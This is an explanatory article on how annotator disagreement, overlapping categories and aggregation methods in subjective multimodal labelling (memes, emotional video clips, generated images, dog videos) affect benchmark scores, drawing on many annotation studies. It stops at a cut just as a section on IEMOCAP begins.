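# Annotator disagreement and overlapping categories in subjective multimodal labels, and what they do to model evaluation

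## How images, video and memes get their labels

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a recorded answer to each. No instrument can determine which emotion a film clip shows, whether a picture is offensive, or which persuasion technique a meme uses, so the makers of such benchmarks ask people to choose a category for each item. That category is the label. People who label the same item separately often disagree. The categories also often overlap, so "angry" and "disgusted" may both suit one face. Most benchmarks still record a single answer per question and count a model as correct only if it gives that answer.

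Sorting texts and pictures by written rules is older than machine learning. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, trace the field's best-known quality check, comparing labels from people who worked separately, to content analysis, a research method that language technologists took up in the 1990s. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and found much the same four stages across disciplines: a team designs the task, chooses people and collects their labels, checks the quality, and then either improves the labels or settles the final ones.

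### One meme and three annotators

Suppose a meme shows a photograph of a smiling politician above the caption "Everybody say thank you for the rent". In a benchmark, this meme is one *item*, a single thing that needs a label. An item could also be a photograph, a sound recording or a ten-second clip. The picture and the text are the meme's two *modalities*, or channels of information. On its own, the photograph could come from a campaign leaflet, and the caption could be sincere. A viewer recognizes the sarcasm by putting the two together and knowing that rents have gone up.

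Suppose the team wants to know whether the meme is harmful and which persuasion techniques it uses. The team first writes a category list, which sets the permitted answers, and guidelines for when to use each one. Guidelines for complex projects run to many pages. Klie and colleagues note that guidelines for crowdsourcing, where strangers do small paid tasks online, often fit on the labelling screen.

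The wording of the guidelines can determine a label whatever the annotator thinks of the item. In *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, a meme counts as hateful only if it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or disability. Content that is merely rude or insulting counts as "not hateful". The rent meme is therefore not hateful under this rule, because holding office is not a protected characteristic. A guideline that counted damage to a person's reputation as harm would favour labelling it harmful. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) relabelled memes from five existing datasets under one scheme. The share of labels that changed ranged from 2.26% to 36.54% across the datasets, which the paper attributes mainly to their different definitions and criteria.

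Category lists also change during annotation. *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of political memes in which annotators name the social groups that a meme depicts and the role it gives them, such as hero, fool or villain. Annotators first wrote group names freely, and the team merged and standardised the names until, by the sixth week, no substantially new ones appeared, leaving 38 groups. Klie and colleagues recommend a small trial round for this kind of adjustment, but only 22% of the publications with human annotators in their survey mentioned one.

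An *annotator* is a person who labels items (many papers say "rater" or "coder"). Three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, each label the rent meme without seeing the others' answers. Ana sees it as ordinary political satire and chooses "not harmful". Ben and Carla think it stirs up contempt for the politician and choose "harmful".

The question about techniques allows several answers at once, which makes it a *multi-label task*. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) used a list of 22 techniques for such a task. The list includes "smears", an effort to damage someone's reputation, and "transfer", which projects the good or bad qualities of one thing onto another. Using this list, all three annotators tick "smears". Ben adds "transfer", and Carla adds "appeal to (strong) emotions".

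Annotation teams range from a few people to thousands. Three students, all aged 24, labelled every meme in *IRON-Meme* over three months. Kawamura, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels for video clips from 2,390 crowd workers for *Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation*. One worker labelled 1,584 clips, while others labelled only one.

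AI models now help with labeling too. For a dataset of harmful memes, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmTrace*, had three AI models draft an answer for each meme, then had two trained annotators review the drafts independently and change anything they wanted. It is harder to keep the annotators' judgments independent when both start from the same drafts. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a broad shift from people writing labels to people checking a model's labels, and reports that checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. As precautions, Li and colleagues hid which model had written each draft, shuffled the order, and had annotators label 200 memes without any drafts. Agreement between those labels and the final ones averaged 0.827, where 1 would be complete agreement.

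### Counting heads, naming an emotion, judging harm

Ana and Ben gave different answers about the same meme. Whether more care would have led them to agree depends on the kind of question. Harvey and colleagues call an annotation subjective when it depends on the annotator's own values, feelings or beliefs, and they treat subjectivity as a matter of degree. For example, identifying who is speaking in a video is fairly objective, while determining what the speaker intends is extremely subjective.

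Suppose a crowd stands behind the politician and the question is how many people the photograph shows. Ana counts 14 and Ben counts 15, but they can go back, point at faces and find the one that Ana missed. For *ABACUS* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, two experienced annotators separately counted objects in 600 pictures and agreed on 92% of them, and on 85% of the hard group. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), a study of how image generators handle number words, two people gave exactly the same count for only 57% of 1,520 generated pictures, and for 52% of those where the request was for 12 to 30 objects. They differed most on dense crowds and where one of them had misread what the object was. A third count settled every disagreement. Annotators can disagree often even when a question has a definite answer that they can get closer to by looking again, so the rate of disagreement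 is a poor guide to how subjective a question is.

Looking more closely helps less when the question is which emotion the politician's face shows. The smile might express joy or politeness, or it might be rehearsed, and the best word for it, perhaps "smug", may not be on the list. In DFEW, a collection of 11,967 film clips, ten expert annotators per clip each chose one of seven emotions. According to the distribution that Kawamura and colleagues give, all ten agreed on only 26.6% of the clips, even though DFEW already excludes those with the most scattered votes. In FERV39k-Plus, a collection of 33,467 clips that Kawamura and colleagues built with crowd workers' labels, the winning emotion most often had four votes out of ten. Some of the difference between the two collections may come from using experts in one and crowd workers in the other, and some from the clips DFEW excludes.

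Deciding whether the meme is harmful takes a value judgement as well as a reading of the picture. The annotator has to decide whether mocking an office-holder does damage, and whether that damage outweighs the right to mock. Ana and Ben can both follow the guidelines carefully and still disagree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that assuming one true answer makes sense for a question on which people largely agree, such as "Does this image contain a bird?", but often does not for one such as "Is this comment toxic?". Bollici and colleagues found similar variation within a single set of memes, where annotators agreed most on whether a group appears as the meme-maker's own side or as the target, and least on the role the meme gives the group. They suspect that personal interpretation and unspoken assumptions about groups explain the low agreement on roles. Annotators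 can also disagree because of a slip of attention or vague instructions, and the next section separates these causes.

### From three answers to one label

The usual scoring method needs one answer per item. A *hard label* is a single category recorded as the right answer, which for the rent meme would be "harmful" if Ben and Carla's label is chosen. A *soft label* keeps the share of annotators who chose each category, which for the same meme is two thirds "harmful" and one third "not harmful". Kawamura and colleagues derive both kinds from the same ten votes per clip. *Aggregation* is any rule that turns several annotators' labels into one. Benchmark makers commonly do this by voting, discussion or removing disputed items.

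In a majority vote, Ben and Carla outvote Ana and the meme enters the benchmark as "harmful". In a multi-label task, each label can be put to the vote separately. Bollici and colleagues kept whatever at least two of their three annotators had agreed on, so the rent meme would keep "smears" and lose "transfer" and "appeal to (strong) emotions". Munir and colleagues describe majority voting as standard practice. Klie and colleagues surveyed publications on text datasets. Of those that had several labels per item to reconcile, 34% used majority voting, 14% had a skilled person pick the final label by hand, and 46% did not report their method clearly or at all. The shares for images and video may differ.

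A team can also drop the items that its annotators dispute. If it requires a unanimous answer, it drops the rent meme. Kawamura and colleagues removed every clip on which two emotions tied for first place. Teams often combine voting with removal. The *IRON-Meme* annotators, for example, labelled 1,410 memes, of which 1,112 reached the two-out-of-three threshold, and two further exclusions left 1,110 in the benchmark.

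When annotators settle the labels among themselves through discussion, the process is called *consolidation*. Ana might persuade Ben and Carla that jokes about officials are normal political speech, or she might give way. Dimitrov and colleagues had their three annotators and three other team members discuss every meme, including those on which nobody had disagreed. They discarded five memes because the discussion led to no clear conclusion. For the dataset *BanglaMemeEvidence* (2026), annotators picked out sentences that explain the background of Bengali memes, and they also discussed their differences until they reached a consensus.

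In *adjudication*, another person settles the disputed label. Dana, who has not labelled the rent meme, looks at the three answers and decides. The *ABACUS* team used a third person whenever two counts differed. Li and colleagues combined the methods by having a third annotator review each disagreement independently before all three discussed it. Klie and colleagues, and Harvey and colleagues, use "adjudication" more broadly for any way of arriving at the final labels, including majority votes, so a paper that mentions adjudication may not have used an additional person.

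### What a test score compares

A model receives the rent meme and answers "not harmful". The recorded label is "harmful", so the scoring program marks the answer wrong. Accuracy, the usual measure according to Plank, is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the recorded label. If an equally qualified annotator who agreed with Ana had taken Ben's place, the vote would have been two to one for "not harmful", and the same answer would have been marked correct. *Label uncertainty* is how much the labels would change if other equally qualified annotators, or the same ones on another day, labeled the items again.

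When a question has two possible answers, flipping a label changes whether the model's answer counts as correct. If 10% of the labels flip, a model with 80% accuracy can end up anywhere between 70% and 90%. Gains and losses usually cancel in part, so the actual shift tends to be smaller, but the score alone doesn't show how large it is.

When there are more than two categories, a model can be marked wrong for an answer that was as popular as the recorded one. Suppose five people listen to a voice recording, and two hear sadness, two hear fear and one hears anger. If the tie-breaking rule picks "sad", a model that answers "fear" is marked wrong, although just as many listeners heard fear. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) warns of this effect and adds that a single recorded category hides how much support the winning category had.

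Bollici and colleagues had five people without the annotators' training label 214 of the memes, and scored them against the benchmark's labels as they would a model. The people reached 49.4 on a 100-point scale that balances wrong picks against missed ones, while the best model, Gemini-3.6, reached 58.7. Bollici and colleagues attribute the gap to individual people's limits and differing interpretations and to the model's wider background knowledge, and say that it needs more study. But the labels record how three trained students interpreted the memes using one set of guidelines, and an outsider may reasonably interpret them differently. The scores may therefore partly measure how closely a person or a model reproduces those three students' judgement.

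## Error, ambiguity and differing viewpoints

It is unclear from the labels alone why Ana disagreed with Ben and Carla about the rent meme. Ben and Carla may have misread the caption, the meme may support two readings, or Ana may think politicians have to put up with more ridicule than other people. The remedy depends on the cause, and a team that guesses wrong can discard a considered opinion or keep a mistake. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of labelling problems (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity) because each often needs a change at a different point in the labelling process. Three causes are enough for most of the arguments in this field: the annotator makes a mistake, the item supports several readings, or annotators hold different standards.

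### Telling the causes apart

A slip is a label that the annotator would withdraw on a second look. Suppose Ben overlooks a meme's caption at the end of a long session. He would probably change his answer if he saw the meme again next week. If annotators slip independently and fairly rarely, adding more of them makes a majority for the intended label more likely, although its share of the votes levels off below 100% because some of the added annotators also slip. Clearer guidelines do little for a tired annotator but help one who has misunderstood the rules. Misunderstandings are harder to spot, though. If Ben thinks "smears" covers any criticism at all, he will make the same mistake every time, so asking him to label the meme again will not expose it.

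An item can also support more than one reading. A tenant might post the rent meme to mock the politician, and a landlord might post it to mock tenants who complain. With more annotators, the split can be measured more precisely, but it remains. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) credits Pavlick and Kwiatkowski with showing this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. An annotator who sees both readings may well choose differently on another day. A guideline such as "when in doubt, assume sarcasm" will raise agreement without making the meme any clearer. Similar disagreement arises when two categories both fit one item.

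When annotators' standards differ, Ana may read the meme exactly as Ben does and still judge it harmless. The split then depends on who does the labelling. Ten more annotators who share Ana's politics could reverse the majority, and a thousand from the same unrepresentative pool would only produce a more precise figure for that pool. Ana will give the same answer if asked again next month. A strict guideline can get her to write "harmful" against her own opinion, which some projects want. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) classes disagreement that follows partisanship, race or gender as irreducible, and separates it from disagreement that better items or a better protocol can remove.

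One round of votes is not enough to distinguish ambiguity from differing standards. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators label a meme "harmful". They might all be torn, each with a 60% chance of choosing that label, or 60 might be sure that the meme is harmful and 40 sure that it is not. If they voted again, torn annotators would repeat their own label only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while convinced ones would always repeat it.

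### A model of belief and expression

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn these distinctions into a statistical model. They start from survey research, which treats a recorded answer as a true value plus an error. A person who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next. For labelling, they attach the true value to the item and split the error into three parts:

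Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

- Yᵢⱼₜ is the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*.
- μⱼ is the item's true label.
- βⱼ is the item's difficulty, which affects everyone who labels it.
- ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency across items, such as a lack of expertise or a habit of choosing one answer.
- σᵢⱼₜ is the passing noise of that occasion, such as tiredness or distraction.

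This version has one right answer per item. For questions on which people can reasonably differ, Chew and colleagues add δᵢⱼ, the stable difference between how annotator *i* interprets item *j* and how annotators in general interpret it:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

The label comes from a partly random process, *f*. The first entry in the brackets, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, is what this annotator believes the right answer is. The other three affect how reliably the recorded label matches that belief.

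Their examples involve judging whether a remark is offensive. Two annotators each label "You're being ridiculous" twice. One calls it offensive both times and the other calls it inoffensive both times, which is a difference in belief (δ). Both annotators change their answer the second time they label "Oh, that's just perfect", because the remark depends on context they lack (β). Both believe that sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss" (ρ).

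Because labels are categories, the terms add up to a score, which an S-shaped curve converts into the probability of a correct label. As a result, the same lapse lowers that probability more on hard items. On the logistic curve, one of the usual choices, a one-point drop in the score lowers the chance of a correct label from 98% to 95% on an easy item, and from 73% to 50% on a harder one.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, which contains 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Four annotators labelled every pair and gave a reason for each label. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and its reason made sense, without knowing who had written them. When the team counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items with more than one accepted answer had about nine times the odds of error. When the team counted an error only where annotators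 later rejected their own reasoning, the standard deviation on the model's scale was 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that truth in this task is more individual than shared.

The evidence for that conclusion comes from only four people, and the model deserves a stronger test. The consensus analysis has two "occasions" per label, but these are two scorings of a single act of labelling, so nobody in it labels the same item twice. In a third analysis, of who accepted whose labels, the variance was 1.16 between judges and 0.94 between items, but only 0.02 between the people whose labels were judged and 0.23 between particular pairings. Chew and colleagues had expected the last two figures to be far larger than the variance between items if truth were individual. They describe their diagnostic as evidence of differing interpretations, not proof, since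 two people may also agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Having annotators label the same items twice separates passing causes of disagreement from lasting ones. Suppose Ana labels a meme "harmful" with probability *a* each time she sees it, and Ben does so with probability *b*. Over two rounds, Ana contradicts herself with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) and Ben contradicts himself with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). They contradict each other with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Subtracting the average of the two self-contradiction rates from this probability leaves (*a* − *b*)². If the first answer does not influence the second, the average self-contradiction rate measures the disagreement that comes from slips and indecision between readings, and the excess measures lasting differences between people.

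Few researchers collect data on how well annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2022 and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 publications reported this self-agreement, though many of the others had no reason to. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Most had annotators repeat items within the same session, when they may remember their answers. Two that compared intervals found that consistency fell as the gap grew.

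Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test with 50 items from each of four English text datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed strongly. They recruited crowd workers in the United States who had English as a first language and a perfect approval record, and invited them back for a second round after two weeks. Thirty people started, and 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

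| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with own earlier label | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Does the word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

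Annotators contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. No individual was much more consistent than the rest, with self-agreement ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%. Overall, people disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves 7.5 points, so lasting differences between people account for less than a quarter of the disagreement. This gap was largest for the question closest to logic and modest for offensive language, where one would expect personal values to matter most. Abercrombie and colleagues had predicted that the social tasks would be more subjective than the linguistic ones, but the results did not support this. The items were few and chosen for being disputed, so the proportions may not hold for a whole dataset.

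The team also hoped to diagnose single items this way. Low agreement between people combined with high self-agreement would mark an item as subjective, and low agreement of both kinds would mark it as ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled. By this scheme, 14.5% of the items were subjective and 36.5% ambiguous. Two postdoctoral researchers then read the items and sorted them into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their sorting had no significant relation to the agreement figures. They also agreed little with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means complete agreement) of 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. Either the scheme fails for single items or trained readers cannot recognise the causes of disagreement by reading, and the experiment does not show which.

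Annotators' inconsistency when they repeat a task doesn't necessarily mean that the question is subjective. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in spoken-style descriptions of video clips and later did 30 of the clips again. On the Italian descriptions, the kappa between their first and second rounds was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing, but 0.26 for "wrong action" and 0.19 for "missing name". Whether a description gets an action wrong is close to a factual question, yet annotators often changed their minds about it. Each figure is based on a few dozen marks at most.

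When annotators label the same item twice, the time between the two labels affects what the comparison measures. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) repeated 20 clips unannounced in the same session, at least 20 places after their first showing. This can catch lapses of attention, but annotators may remember their first labels and so look more consistent than they are. A long gap allows people to learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied annotators' growing competence by having them label the same texts before and after the main task, so a changed label there may be an improvement. Repeats cannot separate a lasting error from a lasting belief, however many there are. An annotator who regularly misses sarcasm gives the same labels as one who finds sarcasm harmless, and telling them apart requires the annotator's reason or a later review of the label.

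### Who finds a generated image harmful

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), the largest multimodal study of differing standards, recruited annotators specifically to compare demographic groups. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a written prompt and the image an AI model generated from it. The study crossed two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups to get 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each through an online platform, all living in the United States or the United Kingdom. Each annotator judged roughly 50 pairs. The main analysis covers 31,980 responses from 637 annotators, or about 32 responses per pair.

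The pairs came from a public challenge in which participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that produce unsafe images. Five annotators trained in safety policy had already judged every submission, and Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to the pairs with the most evenly split judgments. The final set has 450 pairs concerning bias, 300 with sexually explicit content and 250 with violence. DIVE is therefore a sample of disputed cases, and people would presumably disagree less about ordinary generated images.

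Annotators rated how harmful they found the image, and how harmful other people would find it, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely").

| Annotators | Mean harm, own view | Mean harm, others' view as they imagined it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
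| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Groups differed more in their own views than in their guesses about other people's views. Black and White annotators differed by 0.43 points in their own views and by 0.20 in their guesses. This fits different standards better than different perceptions, because annotators who saw quite different things in the images should also have disagreed about what would upset others. Gender and ethnicity made a clear difference, but age made almost none.

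Differences between demographic groups are statistically reliable but small beside the differences between individuals within each group. A woman's rating was higher than a man's with probability 0.55, and a Black annotator's was higher than a White annotator's with probability 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. Agreement across all annotators was 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale. Black annotators aged 18 to 27 had the highest agreement within a group, at 0.33, compared with 0.24 between them and everyone else. After correction for the number of comparisons, only Black annotators as a whole and the two younger age groups of Black annotators agreed reliably more among themselves than with others.

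Small differences can still change labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety check by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. Of the 450 bias pairs, samples of South Asian, Latinx or Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 that samples of other annotators passed. Samples of White annotators passed 17 that the others flagged. So the make-up of a five-person panel could decide the label for about one bias pair in twenty, in a set chosen to be contentious.

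The study's limits make it hard to tell how far group membership explains differences in ratings. Its "South Asian" group includes Southeast Asians, and its "East Asian" group includes people from the Middle East. The team did not have the backgrounds of the annotators trained in safety policy, so it could not tell whether their labels differed because of expertise or experience. Rastogi and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the prompt, the image and the interaction of the two. For the prompt "beautiful secretary", an annotator might object to the phrase, to the picture, or to that picture as an answer to that phrase, and the rating would be the same. The interface showed the prompt first and hid the image until the annotator asked to see it.

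### Noise or information

The older view treats disagreement as noise to reduce by training, supervision and voting, and good evidence supports it where labels have definitions. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) had an expert in argumentation recheck persuasion-technique labels on memes after the annotators had discussed them and agreed. The expert found 706 labels that did not belong, 1,102 that were missing and 193 that named the wrong technique for a passage. The expert also met the annotators every week, and by the third week errors were significantly lower than in the first. Labels that did not belong came in bursts and declined after feedback, which suggests that annotators had misunderstood the definitions. Missing labels persisted longer, and Bassi and colleagues suspect that overload, wavering attention and differing interpretations of the memes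 caused them.

Some noise comes from carelessness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examines two sets of judgements in which the original researchers had identified 15% and 19% of annotators as low-quality. Treating all of these annotators' answers as opinions would misrepresent what people think.

The usual ways of removing noise can also remove dissent. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common methods that score annotators by their labelling behaviour, and found that they often removed people who honestly disagreed. Most careless annotators gave answers with the same statistical profile as everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with the majority quite often. The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators.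 Beyond about 5%, the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine annotators. DIVE's own quality control risked the same problem because it flagged people who chose "not harmful" very often, as both careless and tolerant annotators would. A person then reviewed each flagged case, looking at comments and timing.

Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that labelling has improved. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, points out that agreement can rise because annotators stop placing boundaries arbitrarily or because real differences between them disappear.

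The opposing view is that disagreement is often information. According to *What Majority Labels Hide*, Aroyo and Welty argued that it frequently reflects real ambiguity in the items. Plank prefers the word "variation", since "disagreement" implies that two answers cannot both be right, and cites work that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Perspectivists build on this view. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of perspectivism, which keeps every annotator's label, from a strong form, which also uses the disagreement in training and evaluating models. Perspectivism is supported by evidence that experts do not always agree either. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reports low to moderate agreement even among the experts who had drawn up the categories.

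The weakness of this position is that it can excuse careless work. If any label might express a valid perspective, a team has no grounds for rejecting one, and it can explain away the results of a badly run project as diverse viewpoints. Supporters of keeping disagreement concede much of this. Plank calls telling errors from signal an open challenge. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that observed disagreement may mix differences in perspective with confusion and fatigue. It is hard to attribute settled viewpoints to the 16 crowd workers who contradicted themselves on a quarter of their labels.

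So the claim that a label expresses a viewpoint needs evidence, such as a pattern across a group. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate right answer for each group of annotators, along with each person's competence. Standard methods can mistake a minority group for poor annotators, but in simulations this model recovered the minority's correct labels from a quarter as much data as the majority had. It overestimates rare disagreement and underestimates common disagreement. It also works less well when too few members of the minority have labelled an item, so few benchmarks with three annotators per item could use it.

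Smaller teams can ask annotators to explain their labels. In the VariErr data, Chew and colleagues estimate that a typical label had about a 90% chance of being accepted once the judge had read its explanation. There is a good case for keeping a minority label if its annotator chooses it again weeks later and a colleague who chose differently accepts the reason for it.

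## What image, sound and text together do to agreement

Ana might explain her label for the rent meme by pointing to the caption, which she takes as a joke, while Ben might point to the politician's smile, which he finds smug. Each modality gives annotators more evidence. A picture can clear up ambiguous text, but it can also contradict the text, and then the label depends on which one the annotator trusts.

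Such contradictions are common. CH-SIMS, a collection of 2,281 Chinese video clips, has separate sentiment labels for the words, the voice, the face and the whole clip. *UniC*, by Du, Labat and colleagues, reports that 20–30% of the single-modality labels in CH-SIMS differ from the whole-clip label on whether the sentiment is positive, neutral or negative.

### Labelling the words, the voice and the face separately

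Most datasets record one label per clip, so readers can't tell which modality produced it. Du and colleagues built the UniC dataset to find out, using 965 clips of about ten seconds from English-language reviews on YouTube. Three students at Ghent University labelled the clips in four forms: the transcript, the sound, the silent video and the whole clip. For each form they chose a main emotion (joy, contentment, surprise, confusion, neutral, disappointment or disgust), could add a second one, and scored the sentiment from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). For 811 clips, only one student did the labelling, so the agreement figures come from the smaller set that all three labelled.

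| Form of the clip | Agreement on emotion (kappa) | Agreement on sentiment before training | Agreement on sentiment after training | Clips with a second emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.468 | 0.325 | 0.437 | 13% |
| Sound | 0.297 | 0.300 | 0.337 | 18% |
| Silent video | 0.334 | 0.105 | 0.342 | 30% |
| Whole clip | 0.311 | 0.307 | 0.315 | 27% |

The students agreed less about whole clips, which added a voice and a face to the words, than about transcripts. Du and colleagues suggest that people share an understanding of words such as "awesome" and "boring" but have no common definitions for a tone of voice or a raised eyebrow. Mixed emotions may be another reason. Students noted a second emotion twice as often for whole clips as for transcripts, and two people who both notice joy and disappointment can still differ over which is the main emotion.

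The team's clip selection also favoured the text. They ran a sentiment classifier over the subtitles, ranked the videos by how few passages it labelled neutral, and cut the clips at subtitle boundaries. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the dataset towards emotion expressed in words. The transcript might have less of an advantage in clips chosen for their faces or voices.

Of the three single modalities, text also came closest to the whole-clip label on sentiment, and silent video was furthest from it. The pilot study, which Du, Labat and colleagues, in *Unimodalities Count as Perspectives in Multimodal Emotion Annotation*, published in 2023, put numbers on this using 94 of the clips. They fitted an equation that predicts the whole clip's sentiment score from the other three:

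whole clip = 0.395 + 0.376 × text + 0.284 × sound + 0.230 × silent video

These weights are averages and can be badly wrong for a single clip. In one UniC clip, the speaker says "so much fun" while glowering. The annotator scored the text 5, the sound 5 and the silent video 1, for which the equation gives 3.9, or fairly positive. But the annotator scored the whole clip 2 and labelled it disgust. Someone who trusted the words more could have labelled it joy.

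The modality whose scores were closest to those for the whole clip also varied with the person and the sample. Text was closest for two of the three students in the pilot, and sound was closest for the third. In a subset of 30 clips, sound was closer than text on average. The sound scores partly reflect the words, because the students were told to ignore what the speaker said but, as Du and colleagues admit, could not fully do so. Only 25.5% of the pilot's sets of four scores had the same sentiment in all four forms.

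The pilot also tested training. After labelling all 94 clips alone, the students spent four hours labelling and discussing 64 of them together, mostly as whole clips. They then relabelled the other 30 alone. Agreement on sentiment rose most for silent video, where it had been lowest, and hardly changed for whole clips. On the original list of 26 emotions, however, whole-clip agreement rose from 0.155 to 0.325. For four of the six pairs of modalities, the students also became more alike in how far apart they placed the two. Du and colleagues see this as a loss of variety in perspectives and recommend moderate training. No comparison group relabelled the clips without training, so part of the change may come from seeing them a second time.

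### Reading the transcript first

An annotator who reads "so much fun" and writes "joy" may then take the glower for play-acting. This influence of a first judgement on later ones is called *anchoring*, and the order in which an interface shows the modalities can cause it. In UniC, the students received the forms in shuffled order, never with two forms of the same clip in a row. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoMM*, had their annotators label the text of every clip, then every soundtrack, then every silent video, explicitly to reduce anchoring. Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025), in *MuSaG*, a dataset of German sarcasm, went furthest and never gave an annotator the same statement in two forms. The drawback is that different people label different forms, so differences between the text and sound labels may partly reflect differences between annotators.

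Other projects use a fixed order with the text first. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) split six annotators into two teams, each responsible for half of a dataset of Spanish videos. For each half, the responsible team labelled the transcripts as sexist or not, the other team labelled the sound, and the responsible team then labelled the full videos. On YouTube Shorts, agreement rose from 0.69 for the transcript to 0.81 for the full video in one team and stayed at 0.67 in the other. On an earlier set from TikTok and BitChute, it rose in both teams, from 0.72 to 0.83 and 0.85. The annotators had judged each video's transcript before they watched it, so that judgement may have influenced their video labels. The propaganda-meme annotators of Dimitrov and colleagues likewise saw the settled text labels before they labelled the whole meme.

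*Text Takes Over* (2025), a study of how models recognise a speaker's intent, asked annotators to go through combinations of modalities in order and record the smallest one that let them classify the clip. The combination of words, sound and picture came last, so an annotator who felt sure earlier would not have judged the clip as an ordinary viewer sees and hears it.

None of these projects showed the text first to some annotators and last to others, so they do not measure how strong anchoring is. Direct comparisons between modalities are rare in general, according to *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares people's preferences for the same content as text and as audio.

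### Dog videos with and without scenery and sound

Another way to study an added modality is to show the same video with and without it. *CREMD* (Baek, Cao and Blackwell, 2026) did this with 402 videos of dogs. Each video had two silent versions, one cropped by software to show only the dog and one showing the whole scene. For 119 of the videos, a third version added sound to the whole scene. In total, 23 people labelled 923 clips as happy, angry, fearful, neutral or "other", and could choose more than one label. Agreement was the share of votes that went to a clip's most popular emotion. The median was 0.69 for the cropped dog, 0.71 with the scene and 0.75 with scene and sound.

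Showing the scenery made a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). When they could see it, annotators moved votes from "neutral" to "happy", which suggests that some had been choosing "neutral" for lack of evidence.

The effect of sound was inconclusive (p = 0.173). Baek and colleagues had no version with sound but without scenery, because few videos had clean recordings of the dog and many had speech or music over them. The 119 clips with sound also had a disproportionate share of intense emotions, which people may find easier to agree on even without sound. Annotators gave anger and fear the top intensity rating more often when they could hear the dog. Baek and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence, but people can become more confident without agreeing more.

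Differences between groups of annotators looked larger than those between versions. Median agreement was 0.80 among people without dogs and 0.69 among dog owners, 0.79 among men and 0.67 among women, and 0.75 among people who work with dogs and 0.70 among everyone else. Baek and colleagues suggest that owners see their own pets in the videos. But the smaller group had the higher agreement in all three comparisons, and small groups tend to score higher on this measure by chance. If two people choose at random between two emotions, the more popular one gets 75% of the votes on average, but with ten people it gets about 62%. Some of the gap between the 7 non-owners and the 16 owners may therefore come from group size.

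### Three annotators and three models on IEMOCAP

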